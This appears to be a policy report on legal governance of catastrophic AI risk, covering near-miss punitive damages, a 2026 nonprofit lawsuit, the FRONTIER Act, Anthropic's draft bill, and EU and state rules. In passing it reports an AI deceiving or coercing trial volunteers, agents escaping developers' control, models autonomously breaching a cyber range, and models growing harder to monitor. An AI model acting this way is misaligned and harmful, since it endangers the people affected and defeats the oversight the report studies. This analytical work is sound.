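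None of this makes a developer pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed charging developers for such risks in advance, when smaller accidents reveal the same danger. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. The developer can afford to compensate the people who are hurt. But a system that would do this might have done something far worse, so the court would add punitive damages, beyond the victims' losses, for the catastrophe the developer risked.

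### What a near miss would have to cost

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer with $100bn runs a one in 10,000 risk each year of causing $10tn of harm. The expected harm is $1bn a year. But the developer can't lose more than its $100bn, so it expects to pay only $10m a year, or 1% of the expected harm. Suppose also that the same flaws cause five small accidents a year, each causing $2m of harm. To make up the missing $990m a year, courts would have to add $198m to the award for each accident.

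The next table shows how much this figure depends on the chance of a catastrophe.

| Yearly chance of a $10tn catastrophe | Expected harm per year | Punitive damages needed per accident | Multiple of the victim's $2m loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10bn | $1.98bn | 990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1bn | $198m | 99 |
| 1 in 1 million | $10m | $1.98m | 1 |

A court can compensate someone for an injury without any agreement about catastrophic risk. But to set punitive damages for a near miss, a jury has to estimate that risk, and the correct award could be $2m or $2bn depending on whose estimate it believes. Weil's proposal moves the disagreement from the legislature to the courts. That may be an improvement, since a jury would have evidence from an actual accident, which legislators didn't have.

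Better risk estimates would help both juries and regulators deciding how strict to be. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

American courts couldn't award most of these sums today. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional. Nine times the loss would be $18m per accident, or $90m a year, which is about 9% of the missing $990m. The court has allowed higher multiples, as in 1993, when it upheld a $10m award over a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a company for injuring people outside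 the case, who would include nearly all the victims of a catastrophe.

### Two replies to Weil

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Anderljung replied to the general case for liability. They thought lawsuits could usefully supplement regulation, particularly while officials knew less than developers, but doubted that lawsuits could replace it. They cited the familiar problems of developers that can't pay and users who commit crimes, and added that judges work out the rules slowly, one case at a time.

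Near-miss damages answer the point about money only if near misses happen and injure someone who then sues. This is fairly plausible for loss of control, because misbehaving agents have already affected several organisations. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because failed attempts are rare and someone who gives up halfway injures nobody. If a developer's own tests show that a model could help with a weapon, that is a near miss in the everyday sense, but it gives nobody a legal claim. This is the main reason lawsuits have a role in the table for loss of control and almost none for weapons.

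Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, wants a narrower role for lawsuits than either side. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies to certify developers that choose to apply. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues, in part, that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee, and that juries deciding cases one by one would produce unpredictable rules.

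This seems reasonable for everyday misuse, since few people would want a developer to be liable for every fraudulent email that a customer wrote with its chatbot. But the protection would also cover the misuse that worries people most, and the developer would not be liable even if the certifier had missed the danger. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may also be tempted to be lenient. As with official approval, a legislature could limit the protection to the risks tested and exclude attacks that kill many people.

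### Whether anyone could pay for a catastrophe

The nonprofits suing over frontier AI say that Anthropic described "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" as so great that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. They cite the 10 November amended version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the document that a company files before selling shares to the American public.

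The nonprofits quote only the words about the scale of harm. They paraphrase the part about insurers, and the paraphrase seems to leave something out. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in the original version Anthropic warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover the harm. Expertise matters as well as money, because an insurer that can't estimate a risk may refuse to cover even a modest one. Anthropic also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

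The passage shows that Anthropic thinks an uninsurable catastrophe is possible enough to mention, which counts against leaving such risks to liability alone. It doesn't show that Anthropic expects one, because companies write these warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that nobody told them.

Anthropic could pay for almost any ordinary accident. It had about $131bn on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But that is less than 1% of what covid-19 would cost the United States, which the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 at about $16tn. Victims might also have to share the money with other creditors, since Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800bn on computing power.

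### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their suit tests whether advocacy groups can be the missing challenger for catastrophic risk. They know about the danger, have lawyers, and are acting before the worst harm has happened.

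They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

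They also say that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a wrong that traditionally covers acts like polluting a river. Their evidence includes the recent incidents and the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly".

The nonprofits first have to show that they have the right to sue. Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the general public. Voters then limited private suits to those who have "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

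This may be enough in California. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. That work had to serve the group's existing mission and couldn't be preparation for the lawsuit. Standing would be harder to establish in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in its 2024 decision on the abortion drug that a group can't acquire standing by spending money to oppose something. If the companies tried to move this case to federal court, as OpenAI did with Florida's, the nonprofits' lack of federal standing could be a reason to send it back to state court.

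Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under this law, so the nonprofits want two court orders. The first would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). The second would stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

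These requests go further than the states' requests. Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, Tuoi Tre News reports. A developer could in principle meet either condition, but a freeze would block a more capable model even if it were demonstrably safer than the current one. A freeze also wouldn't bind developers that the nonprofits haven't sued.

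A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that is better at mathematics and worse at chemistry. California courts can decline to grant an order under this law if granting it would force them to act as a regulatory agency, and the companies will probably ask the court to decline here. Hetzscholdt finds the nonprofits' evidence of control failures persuasive, but thinks their case for this particular order is considerably harder to make.

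Meta declined to comment on the day, and the other companies didn't immediately respond. None had filed a response by 13 November, and there were no reports of a ruling by early December. OpenAI's reply to Florida suggests what it may argue. It said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed a White House accord that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or penalties.

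The reason for any ruling will matter as much as the result. If the judge finds that the nonprofits haven't lost money or property, a legislature can solve the problem by giving such groups a right to sue. A new right to sue won't help if the judge declines because the case calls for a regulator. The second problem looks more serious because advocacy groups can notice a catastrophic risk and take it to court in time, but they can't provide the safety standard the court would need or the staff to apply it.

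### Signs that a risk is in the wrong place

Any legislature that sorts risks this way will get some of them wrong. Repeated incidents without claims suggest that it has left a risk to affected parties who can't handle it. If a regulator knows of 300 similar incidents and nobody has sued, settled or complained, the chance that such an incident leads to a claim is probably below 1%. If the losses are serious, the regulator should find out what is stopping people from claiming, and screen the risk itself if the law can't remove the obstacle.

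Another bad sign is that claims arise only after irreversible harm. One such claim proves little, since liability normally applies only after someone has been harmed. The regulator should worry if the third or fourth suit is over the same failure as the first, because that means the threat of lawsuits isn't making companies careful enough. Chatbot companies are close to this point. If families keep suing over new deaths in which a chatbot helped a user plan a suicide, officials should test for that failure before release, even if the families win.

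A screen can also be unnecessary. Suppose officials spend two years examining hiring software and find only faults that applicants or rival vendors had already raised. They are duplicating other people's work, and could instead spend the money helping applicants sue.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to weapons, because no outside party is likely to raise that danger first. If a weapons screen finds nothing, the models may be safe or the tests may be poor. To find out which, officials can occasionally give the examiners a model the officials already know is dangerous.

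## Build the official screen

No U.S. federal law requires anyone to examine a frontier model before its release. A legislature that wants to screen models for weapons knowledge, hacking and loss of control can borrow from several laws and proposals, but these differ on almost every choice it would have to make.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, after critics attacked a much longer draft the two had released in June. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic wrote a rival draft and showed it to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October.

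The federal government also has a voluntary system. In mid-2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit advanced models to the government 30 days before release, according to *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026).

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups both with Illinois's SB 315 as closely related laws.

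The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. In May 2026 the Union agreed to postpone most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027.

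The table uses California's law to represent the states.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Voluntary federal review | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; full assessment only for the largest developers | Frontier models | Advanced models, if the company agrees | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500m in yearly revenue | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates |
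| At what stage? | Development, internal use and release | Release and use | 30 days before release | Release, with reports on internal use | Mainly from release |
| Who tests? | The developer and a licensed private evaluator | The developer and a registered private evaluator | The government | The developer | The developer, though the Commission can run its own tests |
| Who judges the result? | The evaluator, or Commerce in an emergency | A federal court | Nobody with power to refuse | The developer | The Commission |
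| Who has to make the case? | Commerce | Commerce | Nobody | The attorney general, for a breach | The developer for compliance, the Commission for a restriction |
| Who can block? | Commerce | A federal court | Nobody | Nobody | The Commission |
| Who pays for the tests? | The developer | The developer | The government | The developer | Each pays for its own |

### Which systems to cover

The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger, but officials know that amount before anyone has tested the model. The FRONTIER Act starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, then sorts developers by size. All of them must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to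 check that the developer follows it. Only a developer with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in spending needs a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework is good enough.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that a developer needs an evaluator only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory could spend $12bn on research, sell nothing and not need one. It would have only the lightest duties, because the middle tier also has a revenue test. Yet its AI system could still escape or be stolen. King would let either test be enough, which seems right.

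King also objects that Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If researchers find more efficient training methods, a smaller training run could produce an equally dangerous model. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Regulators could manage a low threshold if most models got only a quick first test, much as the American patent office checks every application for secrets but sends few to defence experts.

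### When to look

A check before release is well timed for misuse by customers, who can't misuse a model they don't have. But it comes too late for loss of control, which can happen before release, as July's break-in at Hugging Face showed. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's breakout from a developer's test environment as a reason for it, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill extends the evaluator's work to models that a company uses only internally, and lets Commerce suspend even the development of a model.

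The bill is weaker when a model is released. The evaluator must report on the company at least every six months, but not on each new model. The developer must publish its own risk assessments by the day of release, and Commerce can order an extra assessment, but otherwise the developer needn't wait for the evaluator's opinion. A new model could therefore reach the public between two reports. The bill is not approval regulation, although some supporters and opponents talk as if it were.

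Six-monthly reports may be enough for a company's security procedures, which change slowly. But Congress should require an evaluator's report on weapons and hacking abilities before each new model is first released or widely used internally. This would delay some harmless models, so there should be few tests.

The screen would also take about 18 months to start if Commerce used all its time. Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the rules for evaluators, and the duty would apply to the largest developers a year after it licensed the first evaluator. The emergency power would apply immediately.

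### Who should test

Developers know their own models best but have an obvious reason not to search thoroughly for their risks. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds private evaluators, called independent verification organizations. To get a licence, an evaluator must show Commerce that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

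King expects competition to improve the evaluators, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may not want a strict one either. To guard against this, the bill requires Commerce to revoke an evaluator's licence if models that the evaluator verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The evaluator can keep its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

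Anthropic's draft has no such protection. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Weapons tests also need people with access to secret intelligence, which private evaluators may lack. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already develops tests, though it has no power over developers. The June draft would have authorised $100m a year for the center, but the FRONTIER Act leaves out that funding. That looks like a mistake, because Commerce might have only days to decide whether an evaluator's warning was right and would need its own experts to do so.

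### What tests can find

Recent results from Britain show that tests can detect a dangerous ability quite clearly. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers try to break into. This one imitated a company with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to compromise it.

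The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what the models can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. To measure that, examiners need a second test in which they try to get past the safeguards.

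Rapid improvement is another reason to test each model. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April. Eight months later, results on the institute's hardest network no longer showed which of the best models was stronger, so an evaluator that chose its tests at the start of a year might find them useless by the end.

Examiners learn less from a model's failures than from its successes. If a model fails all of ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Examiners would need about 300 failures in a row to be equally confident that the rate was below 1%. That many runs would be affordable for some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost a median of $168, so 300 would cost about $50,000, excluding the cost of building the network. But repetition doesn't help if the model could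 succeed with better tools or instructions than the examiners gave it. The institute also reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

### Dangers nobody has thought of

Screening is limited because examiners can't test for a harm that nobody has imagined. This limit is fairly severe in the FRONTIER Act, which covers only catastrophes caused by a model that helps with certain weapons, commits cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a chatbot that contributed to 1,000 deaths in 1,000 separate conversations wouldn't count, and Commerce couldn't add that kind of harm to the list.

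Some precautions help against dangers that nobody has predicted. A developer can protect its model from theft, release it to a few customers first, keep good records and make sure it can switch the model off.

Examiners can then use incident reports to decide what to test for next. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. The July break-in at Hugging Face would apparently have qualified, although it did far less than $1bn of damage. Members of the public could send reports too.

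So the objection doesn't rule out screening for known dangers. But a model could pass every test and still be dangerous, which is why Shavell wanted companies to remain open to lawsuits even after approval.

### Who judges the result

Once the tests are finished, somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model would bring $500bn of benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $10tn of harm. The expected harm is $100bn, so the model would pass easily. Many people would still object to a 1% chance of such a disaster, particularly if the benefits went mostly to others.

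Private evaluators are badly placed to make this political judgment, and they are unlikely to agree on the probabilities. Commerce must approve each evaluator's methods, so it could require some common limits that evaluators can test for, such as a rule that no model may be available to the public if it gives substantial help with a biological weapon.

California's law leaves this judgment to the developer. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation if a large developer doesn't follow its published safety framework, but no official decides whether the framework is any good. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. That overlap with existing practice seems to be why the law passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS that covers the period up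 to June 2026, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

In the European Union, officials make the judgment. A developer can follow a code of practice or show that it complies in some other way, and the Commission can run its own tests on the model. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher.

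Under all of these systems, an official who wants to stop a frontier model has to justify stopping it, so the standard of proof matters a great deal. None of them requires the developer to persuade an authority that the model is safe before releasing it, as a drug company must with a new medicine.

### One warning under two bills

Suppose a licensed evaluator finds that a large developer's newest model, already on sale, gives usable help with a biological weapon. The help isn't publicly available, and the model's safeguards often fail to stop it. Both American proposals would treat this as a catastrophic risk if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage. Both give the evaluator 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk, but they differ sharply on what happens after that.

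| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| When does the developer have to stop? | When Commerce serves an order | When a court grants an order |
| Who goes to court? | The developer, to challenge a final order | Commerce, to get an order |
| What must Commerce show? | At its own hearing, adequate evidence for the order | In court, a foreseeable and imminent risk above the threshold |
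| How much weight does the court give Commerce's view? | A lot; the order stands unless it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful | None; the court decides "without deference" |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. It normally has to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger leaves no time. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model off the market after that, Commerce has to issue a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. It can renew the final order any number of times, but must make new findings each time.

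Violating an order costs up to $10m a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so Commerce would apparently have to show only that the risk exists now, not that somebody is already planning an attack. If the evaluator considers the problem serious but not imminent, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about it. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the evaluator's advice, though Commerce's rules could require some corrections.

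Hashim reports that under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The model could stay on sale until the court granted at least a temporary order. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency or official could suspend the model. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

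Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let C be the cost of suspending a model, H the harm it could cause if it stays in use, and p the chance of that harm. Suspension is worthwhile if

p·H > C

Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost the developer and its customers $5bn, and an attack would cause $1tn of harm. Commerce should act if the chance of an attack during those 45 days is above 0.5%. A court that waited until an attack was more likely than not would be using a threshold 100 times too high. But if the worst possible harm were only slightly above $1bn, the minimum in both proposals, the suspension would cost nearly five times as much as the harm, even if the harm were certain. A single standard of proof can't suit both cases, so the law should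 require less certainty as the possible harm grows.

Narrower orders would also help. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce restrict a model for particular users or purposes, which might remove most of the danger for a fraction of the $5bn cost.

### Anthropic's answer to its critics

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that the government never used the power. The damage thresholds came from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law.

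Cimino compared the court procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz noted that officials can get a temporary order under the workplace law without notifying the employer, but still thought the procedure too slow for harm that can't be undone. Mowshowitz wants the government to take the model down first and argue about it afterwards.

Officials could abuse this power, and Anthropic has reason to worry about it. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of a cybersecurity concern, and that Anthropic suspended them for everyone. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, reportedly called the concern vague and the result of a misunderstanding, but maintained that the government should have the power to restrict dangerous technology.

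This episode supports both sides. The government acted quickly without a special law, so requiring a full court case first could leave the public with less protection than it has now. But a formal procedure would have made officials give reasons and hear the company's answer. The FRONTIER Act would require both, and would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It leaves a fairly large loophole, though, because officials could still use other powers if they relied on a lesser danger.

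The bill also keeps judges out for too long. A developer can't go to court until Commerce issues a final order, except to bring a constitutional claim. Commerce could suspend a model for six weeks, let the suspension lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. A better rule would let the suspension take effect at once but give the developer a court hearing within a week or two.

### Who pays

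The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers choose and pay their own evaluators, and would leave most of the conflict-of-interest rules to Commerce. Anthropic's draft also lets the developer pay, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rule prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an evaluator that reports unfavorable results may still lose next year's contract.

An experiment published in 2013 provides good evidence that this matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

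Congress could copy this by charging the largest developers a fee and letting Commerce assign the evaluators. At first there may be too few qualified evaluators to assign them at random, but central payment would still work. The cost should not be a serious obstacle. An evaluation costing $20m a year would be about 0.6% of the yearly AI spending of the smallest developer that needed one.

### What passing should do to lawsuits

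The two American proposals would mainly displace state rules rather than lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The word "new" makes it a little unclear what would happen to existing laws, but Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate the people who use AI and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers.

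Negligence is a general law of this kind, so most victims could still sue. But a developer might argue that damages for failing to warn about a catastrophic risk amount to a new disclosure rule. Medical device makers have won with a similar argument about safety requirements. Congress could rule out this argument by stating in the law that it doesn't affect claims for damages.

Cimino said Anthropic's draft also preserves state liability law, but Hashim reports that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Florida and the nonprofits suing in California want orders that would restrict new frontier models, so the draft could block much of what they are asking for.

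Cimino defended overriding some state law by citing federal rules on nuclear power and high-risk medical devices. These comparisons help Anthropic less than they seem to, because officials examine a nuclear plant or a high-risk device before anyone may use it, while Anthropic's draft requires no official to examine a model. Federal nuclear law also treats state safety rules differently from damages under state law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a state-law award of damages over a worker's plutonium contamination.

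The FRONTIER Act does contain one large liability shield, for evaluators, which the summary from Trahan's office doesn't mention. After a catastrophe, victims can sue a licensed evaluator that had assessed the model only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. They need clear and convincing evidence, and they lose automatically if the evaluator followed the rules. A company that lost $5bn in a cyberattack couldn't sue the evaluator, even if the evaluator had lied.

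Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable, because a small evaluator could never pay for a catastrophe and might refuse the work if one lawsuit could ruin it. But the fear of being sued also discourages careless assessments. With that fear mostly gone, the public depends on Commerce to notice bad work and revoke the evaluator's licence. Congress could instead make evaluators liable for negligence up to a fixed sum that they could insure.

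Dean Ball's proposal, by contrast, would protect certified developers from suits over their customers' misuse. Whether this is safe depends on how good the certification is. Take the earlier example of a safeguard that costs $2m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100m harm from 5% to 1%. Suppose the developer installs it only if strict liability makes it worthwhile or an examiner notices it is missing.

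| Chance that the screen catches a missing safeguard | Expected yearly harm if 60% of harms lead to a suit | If 30% lead to a suit | If the law bars suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1m | $4.2m | $4.2m |
| 90% | $1m | $1.4m | $1.4m |

When 60% of harms lead to a suit, the developer buys the safeguard without waiting for the examiner. If the law then bars suits, expected harm more than quadruples with a weak screen but rises by only 40% with a strong one. If suits were already too rare to persuade the developer to buy the safeguard, barring them changes nothing.

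The worst combination is therefore a weak screen and a shield against lawsuits that would have succeeded. This could easily happen with cyberattacks if certifiers competed to be lenient, since companies that suffer an attack often have the money and the motive to sue. For biological weapons, the shield would do less damage because few lawsuits would succeed anyway, but the public would depend almost entirely on the screen.

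If a legislature wants to offer developers a shield, it should end the protection when the evidence supporting it is no longer valid. The FRONTIER Act already has a suitable trigger. It requires an evaluator to tell Commerce and the developer within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. The shield could end on the day the developer receives that report, so a developer that kept selling the model unchanged would be liable for harm from then on.

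## Give the remaining risks a working challenger

Official screening of frontier models would leave most AI harms for the people affected to challenge, and many of them can't yet do so. A legislature can often fix this for less than it would cost to screen every system. The right fix depends on which of the six questions has a bad answer.

| What stops a challenge | Repair | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
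| Nobody sees the harm | Notices, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Connecticut's 2026 AI law |
| Fault is hard to prove | Duties to disclose evidence, and presumptions | The EU's new product liability rules |
| Each person loses too little | Joint suits and fixed damages | Illinois's biometric privacy law |
| Everyone waits for someone else | A reward for the first challenger | American generic drug law |
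| The defendant can't pay | Compulsory insurance | American nuclear power |
| Only officials may enforce the law | A private right of action | The US Clean Water Act |

### Tell people what happened to them

Every American state requires companies to notify people when hackers take certain personal data, and class actions often follow soon after the notices. These notices work because the company knows something its customers don't, and the customers can act on it.

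Connecticut will soon try something similar in hiring. From October 2027, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) will require employers that use software as a substantial factor in deciding whom to hire to notify each applicant in writing. The notice must name the software and list the kinds and sources of personal data it will analyse. An applicant rejected by twenty employers could then find out that most of them used the same product.

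But the notice comes before the decision, so it can't include how the software ranked the applicants. The law also doesn't require a bias audit, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out. A more useful notice would follow a rejection and give the rejection rates for older and younger applicants. Few employers have enough applicants to reveal a small difference in those rates, so the software's vendor would have to pool results from employers that use the same settings.

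Incident reports usually go to officials, so they help challengers only if the officials pass them on. An agency that learns that an AI agent broke into a company's network can tell the company. It can also publish reports with private details removed, so a family who thinks their case was a freak accident can find similar cases.

Sometimes only an employee knows about the danger. Connecticut's law bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing rules or contracts that let them punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. The maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation, about one minute's revenue for a developer that takes in $500m a year. The attorney general can also ask for a court order, and an older Connecticut law lets whistleblowers who lose their jobs sue for reinstatement and back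 pay.

A whistleblower may still be giving up a lucrative career. To make up for this, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people 10% to 30% of the money when their information leads to penalties of more than $1m. A legislature could do the same for AI, but it would need larger penalties than Connecticut's $1,000, from which a whistleblower would get at most $300.

### Make the company explain its own product

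Once people know about a harm, they still have to prove who caused it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes this easier for people injured by defective products. Like the 1985 rules it replaces, it makes manufacturers pay whether or not they were careless.

The directive treats software as a product, even if customers only use it online, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

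Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand.

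If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a requirement that an AI system keep activity logs. If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

Even with the company's documents, a claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove a case about a complex system. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

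Suppose that under ordinary rules victims could prove the defect in half of all genuine cases and causation in half, independently of each other. The company would then pay for 25% of the harm it did. If the new rules raised both rates to 80%, it would pay for 64%. The developer in the earlier example, which would buy a $2m safeguard only if it expected to pay for at least half of all harms, would now buy it. These figures are invented, and nobody will know the real effect until courts have decided some cases.

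The directive also keeps a developer liable for dangerous behaviour that its product learns after sale, and for faulty updates under its control. The developer can't exclude liability in its terms of service, or pay less compensation because a hacker exploited the defect.

A company can still avoid paying if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a lot for AI, because developers often don't know how to test for a model's abilities. But under the directive, that knowledge includes whatever emerges while the company still controls the product, so a developer that runs its own chatbot has to keep up with the research.

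### What the European rules leave out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work or for data used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't count by themselves. The rules therefore mainly help injured chatbot users, while a rejected job applicant, a novelist whose book a chatbot copies and a company whose network an AI agent damages can't use them.

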